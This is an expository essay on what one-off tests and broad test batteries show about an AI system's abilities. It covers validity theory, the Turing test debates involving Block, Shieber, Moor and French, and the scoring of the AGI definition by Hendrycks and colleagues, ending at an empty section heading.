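# What One-Off Tests and General Test Batteries Show About an AI System's Abilities

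## How a test result supports a claim about ability

Evaluators find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do mostly by testing it. They may use the Turing test, in which a judge holds a written conversation with the system and has to tell it apart from a human. They may give it a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, or they may run many different tests and combine the results. Each procedure produces a record of what the system did on a particular occasion. People usually draw much broader claims from these records, about how the system will perform next week, on other questions, or in paid work.

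*Performance* is what a system did in a given test, such as answering nine out of ten questions correctly. A *capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, and those conditions are part of the claim. For example, a system may be able to reconcile a bank statement with a calculator but not without one. Capability has to be inferred from performance, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. A system that lacks the capability may pass the test, which is a *false pass*, or a system that has it may fail, which is a *false fail*.

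A *one-off test* is a test that evaluators give on a single occasion and whose result they treat as settling a claim about a capability. A *test battery* is a set of different tests whose results they combine into a profile or a single score. *Repeated evaluation* means testing again on another day, with fresh questions, or after the system has changed. Breadth and repetition protect against different mistakes, and a battery that evaluators run only once is still a one-off test.

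### Reliability and validity

Educational and psychological testers were working on these problems long before anyone had a computer to examine, and most of the vocabulary is theirs. *Reliability*, as the handbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) has it, concerns how consistent scores are over replications of a measurement procedure. That leaves open what counts as a replication. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, lists different occasions, different editions of the test and different raters. These can come apart. A test might return the same score every day for a month and then swing wildly when someone swaps the questions, so a claim that a test is reliable is incomplete until one adds "across what". (The word also describes how consistently a system succeeds at a task. A test that returns a 50% success rate every month is a reliable test of an unreliable system.)

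A *construct* is an ability or characteristic, such as reasoning or anxiety, that a test is designed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. The 2014 chapter *Validity* in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and its partners, defines *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Because validity applies to an interpretation, the chapter calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying which interpretation is meant. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

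A measurement can be highly reliable without being valid. The teaching text *Assessing the reliability of a measurement* gives the example of someone who weighs themselves several times on a bathroom scale while holding a sack of potatoes. The scale shows the same wrong weight each time, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error. The textbook chapter *Psychological Measurement* gives a more extreme example, in which a researcher who believes that finger length reflects self-esteem measures self-esteem by holding a ruler to people's index fingers. The ruler is highly reliable and measures finger length correctly. The person on the scale can correct the error by putting down the sack, but no adjustment to the ruler would make it measure self-esteem.

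According to the *Validity* chapter, a test may measure less than its construct, as when an anxiety test covers only physiological reactions and leaves out thoughts and feelings. It may also measure something extra, as when a mathematics test depends on reading skills that people still learning English may lack. The mathematics test can produce false fails, because a good mathematician may misunderstand the wording. A test that is too narrow can produce false passes, because a candidate may do well on the part it covers but be weak at the rest.

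Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a test to measure a construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, distinguishes three accounts. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. On Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to tasks and other constructs. Researchers check the network by seeing whether scores correlate as it predicts. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account requires only that evidence support the inferences people draw from the score. Freiesleben prefers the network account and objects that the inferential account offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning"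 means.

That complaint is fair, and Kane partly concedes it, since on Freiesleben's reading he too thinks that claims about theoretical constructs typically need such a network behind them. But for the narrower question of what follows from Tuesday's pass, Kane's account is the most useful of the three because it sets out the reasoning step by step. Whether current AI benchmarks would satisfy any of the three accounts is a separate controversy.

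### From behaviour to decision in four steps

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) divides validation into two steps. The first is to write out the whole argument that leads from test responses to a conclusion, including its assumptions. The second is to judge whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. The argument typically runs through four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Some later versions have more, such as the six-inference version that *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) adopts. Four are enough here. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a price index of AI services, uses the same four to audit its own capability scores.

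In an invented example, a software firm gives an AI system a ten-question bookkeeping test with a pass mark of eight, and the system gets nine right. The firm then proposes to let it keep the accounts of small shops, with nobody checking the entries.

Scoring turns what the system did into a number. One question describes a shop that buys a delivery van on credit, and the system correctly records a new asset and a new debt. An automatic marker that compares text may still reject the answer because it gives the amount as "1,200.00" and the answer key has "1200". A marker that checks only the closing balance may give credit for an answer with two errors that cancel out. The key itself may contain a mistake. If any of these things happened, "nine out of ten" misdescribes how the system did on this test and can't support a claim about how it would do on another.

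Generalisation is the step from those ten answers to the score the system would get on other occasions and on other questions of the same kind. Ten questions are a small sample. Suppose a system's answers are independent of one another. If it answers 60% of such questions correctly in the long run, it has about a 17% chance of passing by getting at least eight out of ten. If it answers 90% correctly in the long run, it has about a 7% chance of failing.

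More questions would shrink these errors if they were the right sort of questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are together enough to justify the step for machine-learning benchmarks: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. They add that weaker versions sometimes suffice. The bookkeeping test would break the independence condition if its questions came from a textbook that was in the system's training data, along with the answers. If all ten questions concerned purchases on credit, the test would provide little evidence about payroll or tax. Machine-learning researchers mostly use "generalisation" to mean a model's ability to handle new cases. In Kane's scheme, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*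 explains, the word refers to whether a result carries over to other experimental settings, which is closer to reproducibility.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the test to performance in real work. The test questions state each transaction in a tidy sentence, whereas a real shop's records might be a shoebox of receipts, some of them faded, one duplicated and one for the owner's own groceries. A longer test of the same kind doesn't help here, and Reynolds (2026) explains why in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. The same observations fit the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", a made-up word for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or first examined later and blue. Both hypotheses fit every emerald seen so far, but they predict different colors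 for emeralds first examined after that date.

Nine correct answers likewise fit three descriptions equally well: "can keep books", "can answer bookkeeping questions that supply all the facts", and "recognises the kind of question that appears in textbooks". A hundred more questions from the same textbook would make the score more precise but wouldn't help the firm choose between these descriptions. To do that, the firm could try the system on a sample of real shoeboxes of receipts, or it could vary the feature it is worried about, for example by adding duplicate receipts to otherwise easy problems and seeing how the score changes. The sources of support that Reynolds describes include direct sampling, deliberate variation, background knowledge about which differences matter, and replication with a new family of questions or at a new site.

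Decision is the step from what the system does in the shop to what the firm should do about it, and accurate measurement doesn't settle that. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, Cook and Hatala (2016) give the example of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but by the time they wrote, doctors no longer widely recommended it for screening. It often gives a high reading when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it does find often doesn't improve the outcome. The test is still useful for following the disease in patients who have already been diagnosed and treated. In the bookkeeping case, if the system gets 95% of real entries right, a shop with 400 entries a month will have about 20 wrong ones. The system may still be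 well worth using if an accountant looks over the books, but the firm planned for nobody to check them.

Strong evidence at one step doesn't make up for weak evidence at another. Reynolds quotes Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds that one must first check whether there is a chain. The firm might also run a trial in which an accountant corrects the system's drafts, and find that the finished books turn out well. The test and the trial may both be sound, but the trial doesn't build on the test, because it measured the drafts and the accountant together, and neither study covers the unsupervised use the firm intends. This gap is easy to miss because both studies are described as being about "bookkeeping". A similar gap is easy to miss when a developer tests a bare model and a customer buys a product built around it.

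### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

If a system is correctly marked as having recorded the van purchase properly, it has shown that success is possible under those conditions, and no later failure can undo that. A correctly marked fail is more ambiguous. The system may be unable to do bookkeeping, but it may also have been given an unclear question, put its answer in the wrong format, lacked a calculator, run out of time, or been unlucky on a task it usually gets right. An evaluator has to rule out each of these other explanations before concluding that the system can't do bookkeeping.

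Passing a test gives weaker support to broader claims about ability. A pass is enough to show that a system answered these questions, but the claim that it can do mathematical reasoning needs further support. As the *Validity* chapter notes, a test taker may have followed a standard algorithm that works only on the specific items in the test.

Let *s* be the chance that a system with the capability passes, and *f* the chance that a system without it passes. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by *s*/*f*, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Suppose a test is hard to pass by luck but has many incidental obstacles, so that *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If the odds start even, a pass raises the probability that the system has the capability to about 92%. A fail lowers it only to about 30%, which is far from showing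 that the capability is absent.

Those figures depend on the test. If the answers have leaked and half of the incapable systems pass, a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 55%. If the test is so easy that capable systems pass it 98% of the time and incapable ones pass half the time, a fail is more informative than a pass, lowering the probability from 50% to about 4%. A pass therefore outweighs a fail on tests that are hard to pass without the ability and easy to fail with it. Many tests are like that, but evaluators have to show that theirs is.

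How much a success or failure counts also depends on the kind of capability claim. A single success shows that a system can do a task at least sometimes, but hardly supports the claim that it always does, which a single failure refutes. AI researchers score the two separately, as pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all *k* do). The bookkeeping system, which got nine answers right and one wrong, looks rather good by the first standard but has already failed the second.

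Much of the disagreement about testing AI is about which of these inferences are safe. Some people think that passing a test as open-ended as Turing's proves general ability, others think that a broad battery of tests can measure it, and critics of both views argue that current tests don't measure the abilities they are meant to measure. People in each group also disagree about whether having a capability means producing the best result or a dependable one.

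## The case that passing a Turing test shows general ability

Suppose a machine can hold a typed conversation with a sceptical stranger, on any subject the stranger likes, and the stranger can't tell it from a person. On this view, the machine must then have the abilities people use in such conversations, which include most of what people mean by intelligence. The view is defensible, although many philosophers regard it as refuted. The defence works only for a test much more demanding than a single short chat, and Turing's original proposal was more demanding in several ways that retellings leave out.

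### Turing's game and its scoring

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

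In his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Jack Copeland treats the man-imitates-woman game as part of the scoring protocol, because it supplies the error rate that the machine has to match. If interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 40% of games (an invented figure), a machine that misled them in 40% of its games would have done well. Some commentators infer that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this is unlikely, since Turing later gives the other player's part to a man.

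Turing changed the design in a BBC radio discussion, Newman, Turing and colleagues' *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). In the new version, a jury questions one hidden party at a time. Turing said each jury should judge "quite a number of times" and sometimes face a real man, since otherwise it could safely answer "machine" every time. So he did not intend the test as a one-off.

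Turing's best-known figure comes from his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He offered this as a guess about the progress of engineering, though people often treat it as a pass mark of 30% of judges fooled. In the invented example above, a machine that fooled 30% of interrogators would fulfil the forecast but still fall short of the man's 40%. In the 1952 discussion Turing said that success with no questions barred was at least a hundred years away, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% pass mark unless he had changed his mind in the two years since his forecast.

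### What a conversation can reach

Turing's case for the game depends on the interrogator's freedom to choose the subject. He writes that questions and answers can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The imaginary respondent declines the sonnet, finds checkmate, and gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too low. The error may be a joke, because Turing later says that a machine playing to win would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

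Follow-up questions provide stronger evidence of general ability than variety does. Turing compares the game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether candidates understand a subject or have learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner asking a poet why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The poet replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up the Dickens character Mr Pickwick and Christmas, which is a winter's day, the poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Answering these questions takes some grasp of metre, connotation and Dickens, and the ability to tell when the examiner is teasing. The examiner also chooses each question after hearing the last answer, so the candidate can't prepare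 for a known list, as it could for a fixed benchmark.

Passing a Turing test can show general ability only if "general ability" means ability that can be shown in words within the time allowed. Turing deliberately excludes appearance and physical skill. The players may brag about their strength, but the interrogator can't demand a demonstration. A short conversation also can't include a job that takes a week.

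Turing also claims less for the test than his critics sometimes suppose. He grants that a machine might think so differently from a person that it fails, just as a man pretending to be a calculating machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. This doesn't trouble him, because he claims only that a machine that plays well thinks. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which is sufficient for being alive but not necessary. The philosophical dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether *f*, the chance that a system without the ability passes, is tiny.

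### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tries to show that *f* need not be tiny. He begins by doubting that whether a machine thinks could depend on how gullible its judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, for example, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords, so that any mention of a father might prompt "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program had only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

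Block then gives his opponents the best case he can by removing the judges from the argument and supposing that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's impressions. The improved proposal defines intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Block describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a huge team of programmers writes out all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one, and types its next line. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever reply.

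Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956, but Block adds an analogy to show that performance is evidence of ability only if we can assume the ability isn't someone else's. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. His games are brilliant, but they don't show how well he plays chess.

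*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this diagnosis and locates the machine's deficiency in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Copeland answers more simply that the objection shows an unthinking machine could pass in some possible world where computers can store and search an astronomically large table. That would refute a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible world, but Turing offered a criterion for the actual world. I think Copeland is right about Turing, but the answer still requires someone to show that such a machine is impossible in the actual world, and how many conversations it would take to expose one.

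### Shieber's answer to luck

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber concedes that Block's machine is conceivable, so passing the test does not logically entail intelligence. He proposes a slightly weaker standard that computer scientists call an *interactive proof*, in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, with a small and calculable chance of error.

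His illustration uses two networks of dots and lines. Peter claims that they differ in structure, and Victoria can't check this herself. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ, Peter can tell. If they are the same network drawn twice, he can only guess and will be right half the time. One correct answer therefore proves little, but the chance of *k* lucky guesses in a row is 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

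A conversation isn't a coin toss, so Shieber needs a more general version. Let *t<sub>p</sub>* be the fraction of all possible sequences of remarks to which the system would respond sensibly, including all those that nobody ever tries. Let *t<sub>l</sub>* be the fraction it must exceed to count as having a general capacity. The tester draws *k* sequences at random, each amounting to a short conversation, and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than a fraction *t<sub>s</sub>* of them, where *t<sub>s</sub>* is higher than *t<sub>l</sub>*. A false pass occurs when the system clears *t<sub>s</sub>* in the sample although its true fraction *t<sub>p</sub>* lies below *t<sub>l</sub>*. The probability of that is less than

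*e*<sup>−*ck*</sup>, where *c* = (*t<sub>l</sub>* − *t<sub>s</sub>*)² / (2(1 − *t<sub>l</sub>*)).

Shieber sets *t<sub>l</sub>* at 1/2 and *t<sub>s</sub>* at 3/4. The numerator is then (1/4)² = 1/16 and the denominator is 1, so *c* = 1/16. For a single conversation the bound is *e*<sup>−1/16</sup>, or about 94%, which is too high to be reassuring. It falls to *e*<sup>−6.25</sup>, about 1 in 500, with 100 conversations, to *e*<sup>−18.75</sup>, about 7 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, with 300, and to *e*<sup>−62.5</sup>, about 7 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, with 1,000.

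Shieber gives the chance of a false pass in 300 conversations as 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, both there and in his earlier summary, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), but his own formula gives about 1 in 140 million. He adds that he would expect no false passes even if as many systems were tested as there are people, whereas the formula alone allows several dozen. The mistake doesn't undermine his argument, because the formula gives only a loose upper bound. A direct binomial calculation gives a system that responds sensibly to exactly half of all sequences less than a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of clearing 75% in 300 tries.

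Succeeding in half of all conversations may seem a low bar for general ability. Raising it requires more testing. With *t<sub>l</sub>* at 80% and *t<sub>s</sub>* at 90%, *c* falls to 1/40, and it takes 750 conversations to reach the bound that 300 gave before. The bar can't be 100%, because people are fallible too. But as long as a capable system succeeds in a larger share of conversations than an incapable one, enough conversations will separate them.

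### Shieber's answer to memorised replies

Repetition alone doesn't expose Block's machine, because it answers everything sensibly. Shieber's second argument is about the machine's size. A machine that has memorised replies to one set of conversations needs storage in proportion to their length. But the storage needed to cover any fixed fraction of all possible conversations grows exponentially with length, because each further remark multiplies the number of possible conversations.

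He then asks how much storage the universe could hold. A deliberately generous estimate, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows, is about 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>. Its base-2 logarithm is roughly 670. English carries about one bit of information per character, so about 670 characters, or 140 words, allow more possible conversations than the universe could store replies to. Saying that many words takes less than a minute at 200 words a minute, though only the judge's words count, so a real exchange with replies would take somewhat longer. More accurate physics lowers the storage limit to around 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Even if the rounded estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, about 800 words would be enough.

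This argument rules out verbatim memorisation, but not Weizenbaum's program, which was tiny. A large range of compact programs fall between a complete table of replies and a thinking machine. They use keywords, templates or statistical regularities, and no calculation about storage rules them out. Shieber needs a further premise, that anything with the general capacity and without the enormous table is intelligent, and he doesn't claim to have proved it. He concludes only that Block's argument fails, and leaves open that some other argument against the test might succeed.

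### Which conversations do judges sample?

In both of his arguments, Shieber reasons from the conversations that took place to the ones that didn't. That step requires the premise, which he acknowledges in a footnote, that the tester draws the *k* samples uniformly and independently from the space of all possible sequences. No human judge does this, and it isn't clear that anyone would want one to. If the space contains every string of characters up to some length, nearly all of it is gibberish. The sensible response to gibberish is to say that one doesn't understand, so a very short program that can say this in several different ways would do very well on a truly uniform sample.

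So some conversations in the space need more weight than others. The same bound holds as long as the draws are independent and the weights stay fixed, but *t<sub>p</sub>* now means the weighted fraction of conversations. If the weights come from what judges happen to talk about, the conclusion covers only those topics.

Suppose nine in ten Turing test conversations stay on home towns, jobs and weekend plans, and a program can handle only those subjects. It will pass about 90% of its tests. Another 3,000 conversations with the same kind of judge would measure that pass rate to within about one percentage point, but they would not show whether the program can follow a proof or explain a joke.

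The storage argument weakens in the same way, because the figure of one bit per character is for ordinary printed English, and small talk is more predictable. If a judge picks from thirty stock remarks at each of five turns, there are 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, full conversations. At a hundred characters a reply, a table covering all of them would need about 2.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

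Shieber's footnote also contains the best response to this. A judge who bases each question on the earlier answers can, in theory, catch an incapable system far sooner than random sampling would. If the answers about the weekend sound canned, the judge can ask for one of them again as a limerick, or ask what would have to change for the opposite to be true. Passing with a persistent and inventive judge is therefore much better evidence than passing with one who picks questions at random. But the questions are then no longer independent draws, so the formula no longer gives the error rate. Nobody has an equation for the judge's skill, which determines how strong the evidence is.

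The case also depends on the judge's honesty, which outsiders can't easily check. Shieber points out that a transcript of a successful test doesn't give third parties the same evidence the judge had, because the judge may have kept to subjects the program was built to handle. Researchers call this a "cooked demo". Two tests also don't always provide twice the evidence. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other, so each judge is talking to a human. This is the same as Jones's chess trick, and preventing it requires control over the whole set-up as well as good questions.

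### A pass as inductive evidence

Even without the exponential bound, a pass is still some evidence of intelligence, and James Moor had already argued that this is enough. According to Shieber, Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, regards passes as "a source of good inductive evidence" for intelligence, not as a proof or a definition, so new information could overturn the conclusion. If somebody opened the machine and found a long list of replies, Moor could stop calling it intelligent without giving up the test. This lets him accept what is right in Block's example.

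Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that such evidence supports whatever best explains the machine's replies, and that a certain computational procedure explains them better than intelligence does. Moor answered that intelligence is at least as good an explanation. Stalker's explanation hardly seems to me to be an alternative, since a computer that did think would also be following a procedure. A real rival explanation has to name a particular way of passing without the ability, such as relayed messages, keyword matching, memorised answers or gullible judges. These explanations predict different results, so a tester can check them by isolating the machine, asking new questions or bringing in judges who are harder to fool. A pass is stronger evidence the more of these explanations the tester has ruled out, and rather weak evidence if the tester has ruled out none.

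*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that if success merely indicates intelligence, as Moor holds, the test reveals nothing about what intelligence is, which Turing cared about. This is a fair complaint about Moor as an interpreter of Turing, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a system can do, just as a thermometer is useful to people with no theory of heat. Moor held to the inductive reading in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), while conceding that the results of a 2000 competition for conversational programs had disconfirmed Turing's forecast. Results have changed considerably since then with language models.

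### French's objection

Robert French criticised the test on different grounds in a 1990 paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He imagines islanders who know of only one flying animal, the seagull, and decide that a thing can fly if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes their test can fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail it, so it is a test of seagull flight.

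French thought that an interrogator could probe associations below the level of conscious thought to expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life. The interrogator might ask how well the name "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. People tend to agree on the answers without being able to say why, which French attributed to their having similar bodies and childhoods. He argued that a machine without these would answer oddly and fail, even if it were highly intelligent.

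French's argument doesn't directly challenge the inference from a pass to general ability, and it adds to the reasons for distrusting a fail, which Turing had already conceded. But it does raise an indirect problem for that inference. An interrogator who asks about "Flugly" is looking for signs of humanity, and the answer has little to do with whether the system can plan a project or find the flaw in an argument. The rules reward such questions because the interrogator's job is to identify the machine, not to measure its abilities. A long and hostile interrogation may therefore barely test general ability. Language models also complicate French's prediction, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing and may pick up many of these associations without the experiences behind them.

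### Defending behavioural evidence today

The most prominent recent defence is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, who answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", once one makes fair comparisons and avoids human-centred bias. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they rely on tiers of evidence rather than a single definitive test. This makes their position more defensible than the one Block attacked, since a trick that works in conversation may not work elsewhere, but it also means that passing a Turing test is no longer enough on its own to show general intelligence.

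Critics can object that the comparison judges people and language models only by their outputs. People learned the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose minds nobody designed, whereas engineers built language models and know that training adjusts them until they predict text well. Block was right that facts about a system's internal workings can defeat evidence from its behaviour, so the objection deserves an answer. But knowing how a system was trained is different from knowing how it produces its answers. Block's machine is known to produce its answers by looking them up. A system trained to predict text could have come to do arithmetic either by recalling sums or by carrying digits, and those two methods would support very different expectations about whether it will get the next sum right.

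## The case that a broad battery can measure general ability

A trick that gets a system through one test often fails on a different kind of test. A program that has memorised small talk can't trace a path through a maze, and a chess engine can't proofread a letter. The main argument for test batteries is that when one system does well on many dissimilar tests, general ability becomes a better explanation than a separate trick for each.

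A battery gives stronger evidence of general ability when the shortcuts for passing its tests are unrelated. Suppose a system without general ability has a 20% chance of passing any one of ten tests by a shortcut. If the shortcuts are unrelated, its chance of passing all ten is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If one shortcut works on all ten, for example because the developer trained the system on questions like those in the tests, the chance is still 20%.

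Requiring a pass on every test also fails some capable systems. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass them all only about 35% of the time. Evaluators can avoid this by adding up the scores, but then the result depends on how they add them.

### Ten domains, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a test battery for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based its structure on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of test and using statistics to find which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow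 abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. However, critics dispute whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines.

The battery has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

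| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
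| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

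Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) two, planning one and adaptation (inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback) one. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

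The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions. An evaluator judges by hand whether the system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on an existing dataset as necessary for a task but not sufficient. This approach makes the battery harder to pass by memorising answers, but also somewhat less reliable, since they accept that different people may grade the same system differently.

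Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Users often work around this by putting a whole codebase or a long history into the text the model reads before each answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They also apply the term to internet search when it makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

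These scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The reasoning score, at least, is unlikely to describe the best current models. The definition's reasoning tasks include the ARC-AGI puzzles, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a newer model on a later version, which puts systems in unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and 99.9% with a different harness that preserves its reasoning between requests.

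Yet full marks for reasoning would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. A battery limits how much one exceptional result can change the overall assessment. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition and has long criticized claims about language models, similarly called Astra's result impressive but no proof of AGI in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

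### What an average hides

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. A system that scores 50% in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean, 50%, as one that scores 100% in five and zero in the other five. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 50% for the first system and zero for the second.

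The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. The table shows a system with nine perfect domains and one weak one.

| Score in the weak domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |

Which average is better depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that it mostly can't, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable storage. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, but this analogy doesn't fit well with their score, which adds the components up.

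Fourati doesn't choose a single average. He uses a family of them, with a setting *p* that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If the ten scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>, the average is

*M<sub>p</sub>* = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores. Fourati calculates the average for values of *p* from −1 to 1, and the mean of the results is the "coherence" score. GPT-5 gets 58% at *p* = 1 (he starts from a total one point above the published 57%), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and almost zero at −0.5 and below. Its coherence score is 24%. GPT-4 drops from 27% to a coherence score of 7%.

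The 24% depends on how Fourati handles a score of zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati replaces that zero with a floor of one in a million, and his 16% depends on the same choice. Repeating his calculation on the published scores gives about 23% with his floor and about 36% with a floor of one in a hundred. Graders who award whole points can't distinguish between those two levels of memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the score in one place as "near 0%". The reanalysis does show that GPT-5's abilities are very uneven, but we can't use it to determine how far the model is from AGI.

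As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that its Pro version scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how difficult its designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason for it to match a percentage of human-level ability.

The stricter averages also give odd results for people. A deaf adult would score zero on most of the auditory tasks, and someone who scored zero for the whole domain would have a geometric mean of zero, however well they reasoned. The arithmetic mean would take off ten points, which is still hard to justify but much less absurd. A zero in memory storage more plausibly undermines every other ability, because so much work depends on remembering what happened yesterday. Anyone who treats all ten domains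 as equally indispensable needs an argument for each one.

None of this affects the definition. A system that scores zero in any area can't reach 100%, and if every score is 100%, so is every average in Fourati's family. The choice of average affects only measurements of progress towards that point, but it affects them greatly. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

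### How much the weights matter

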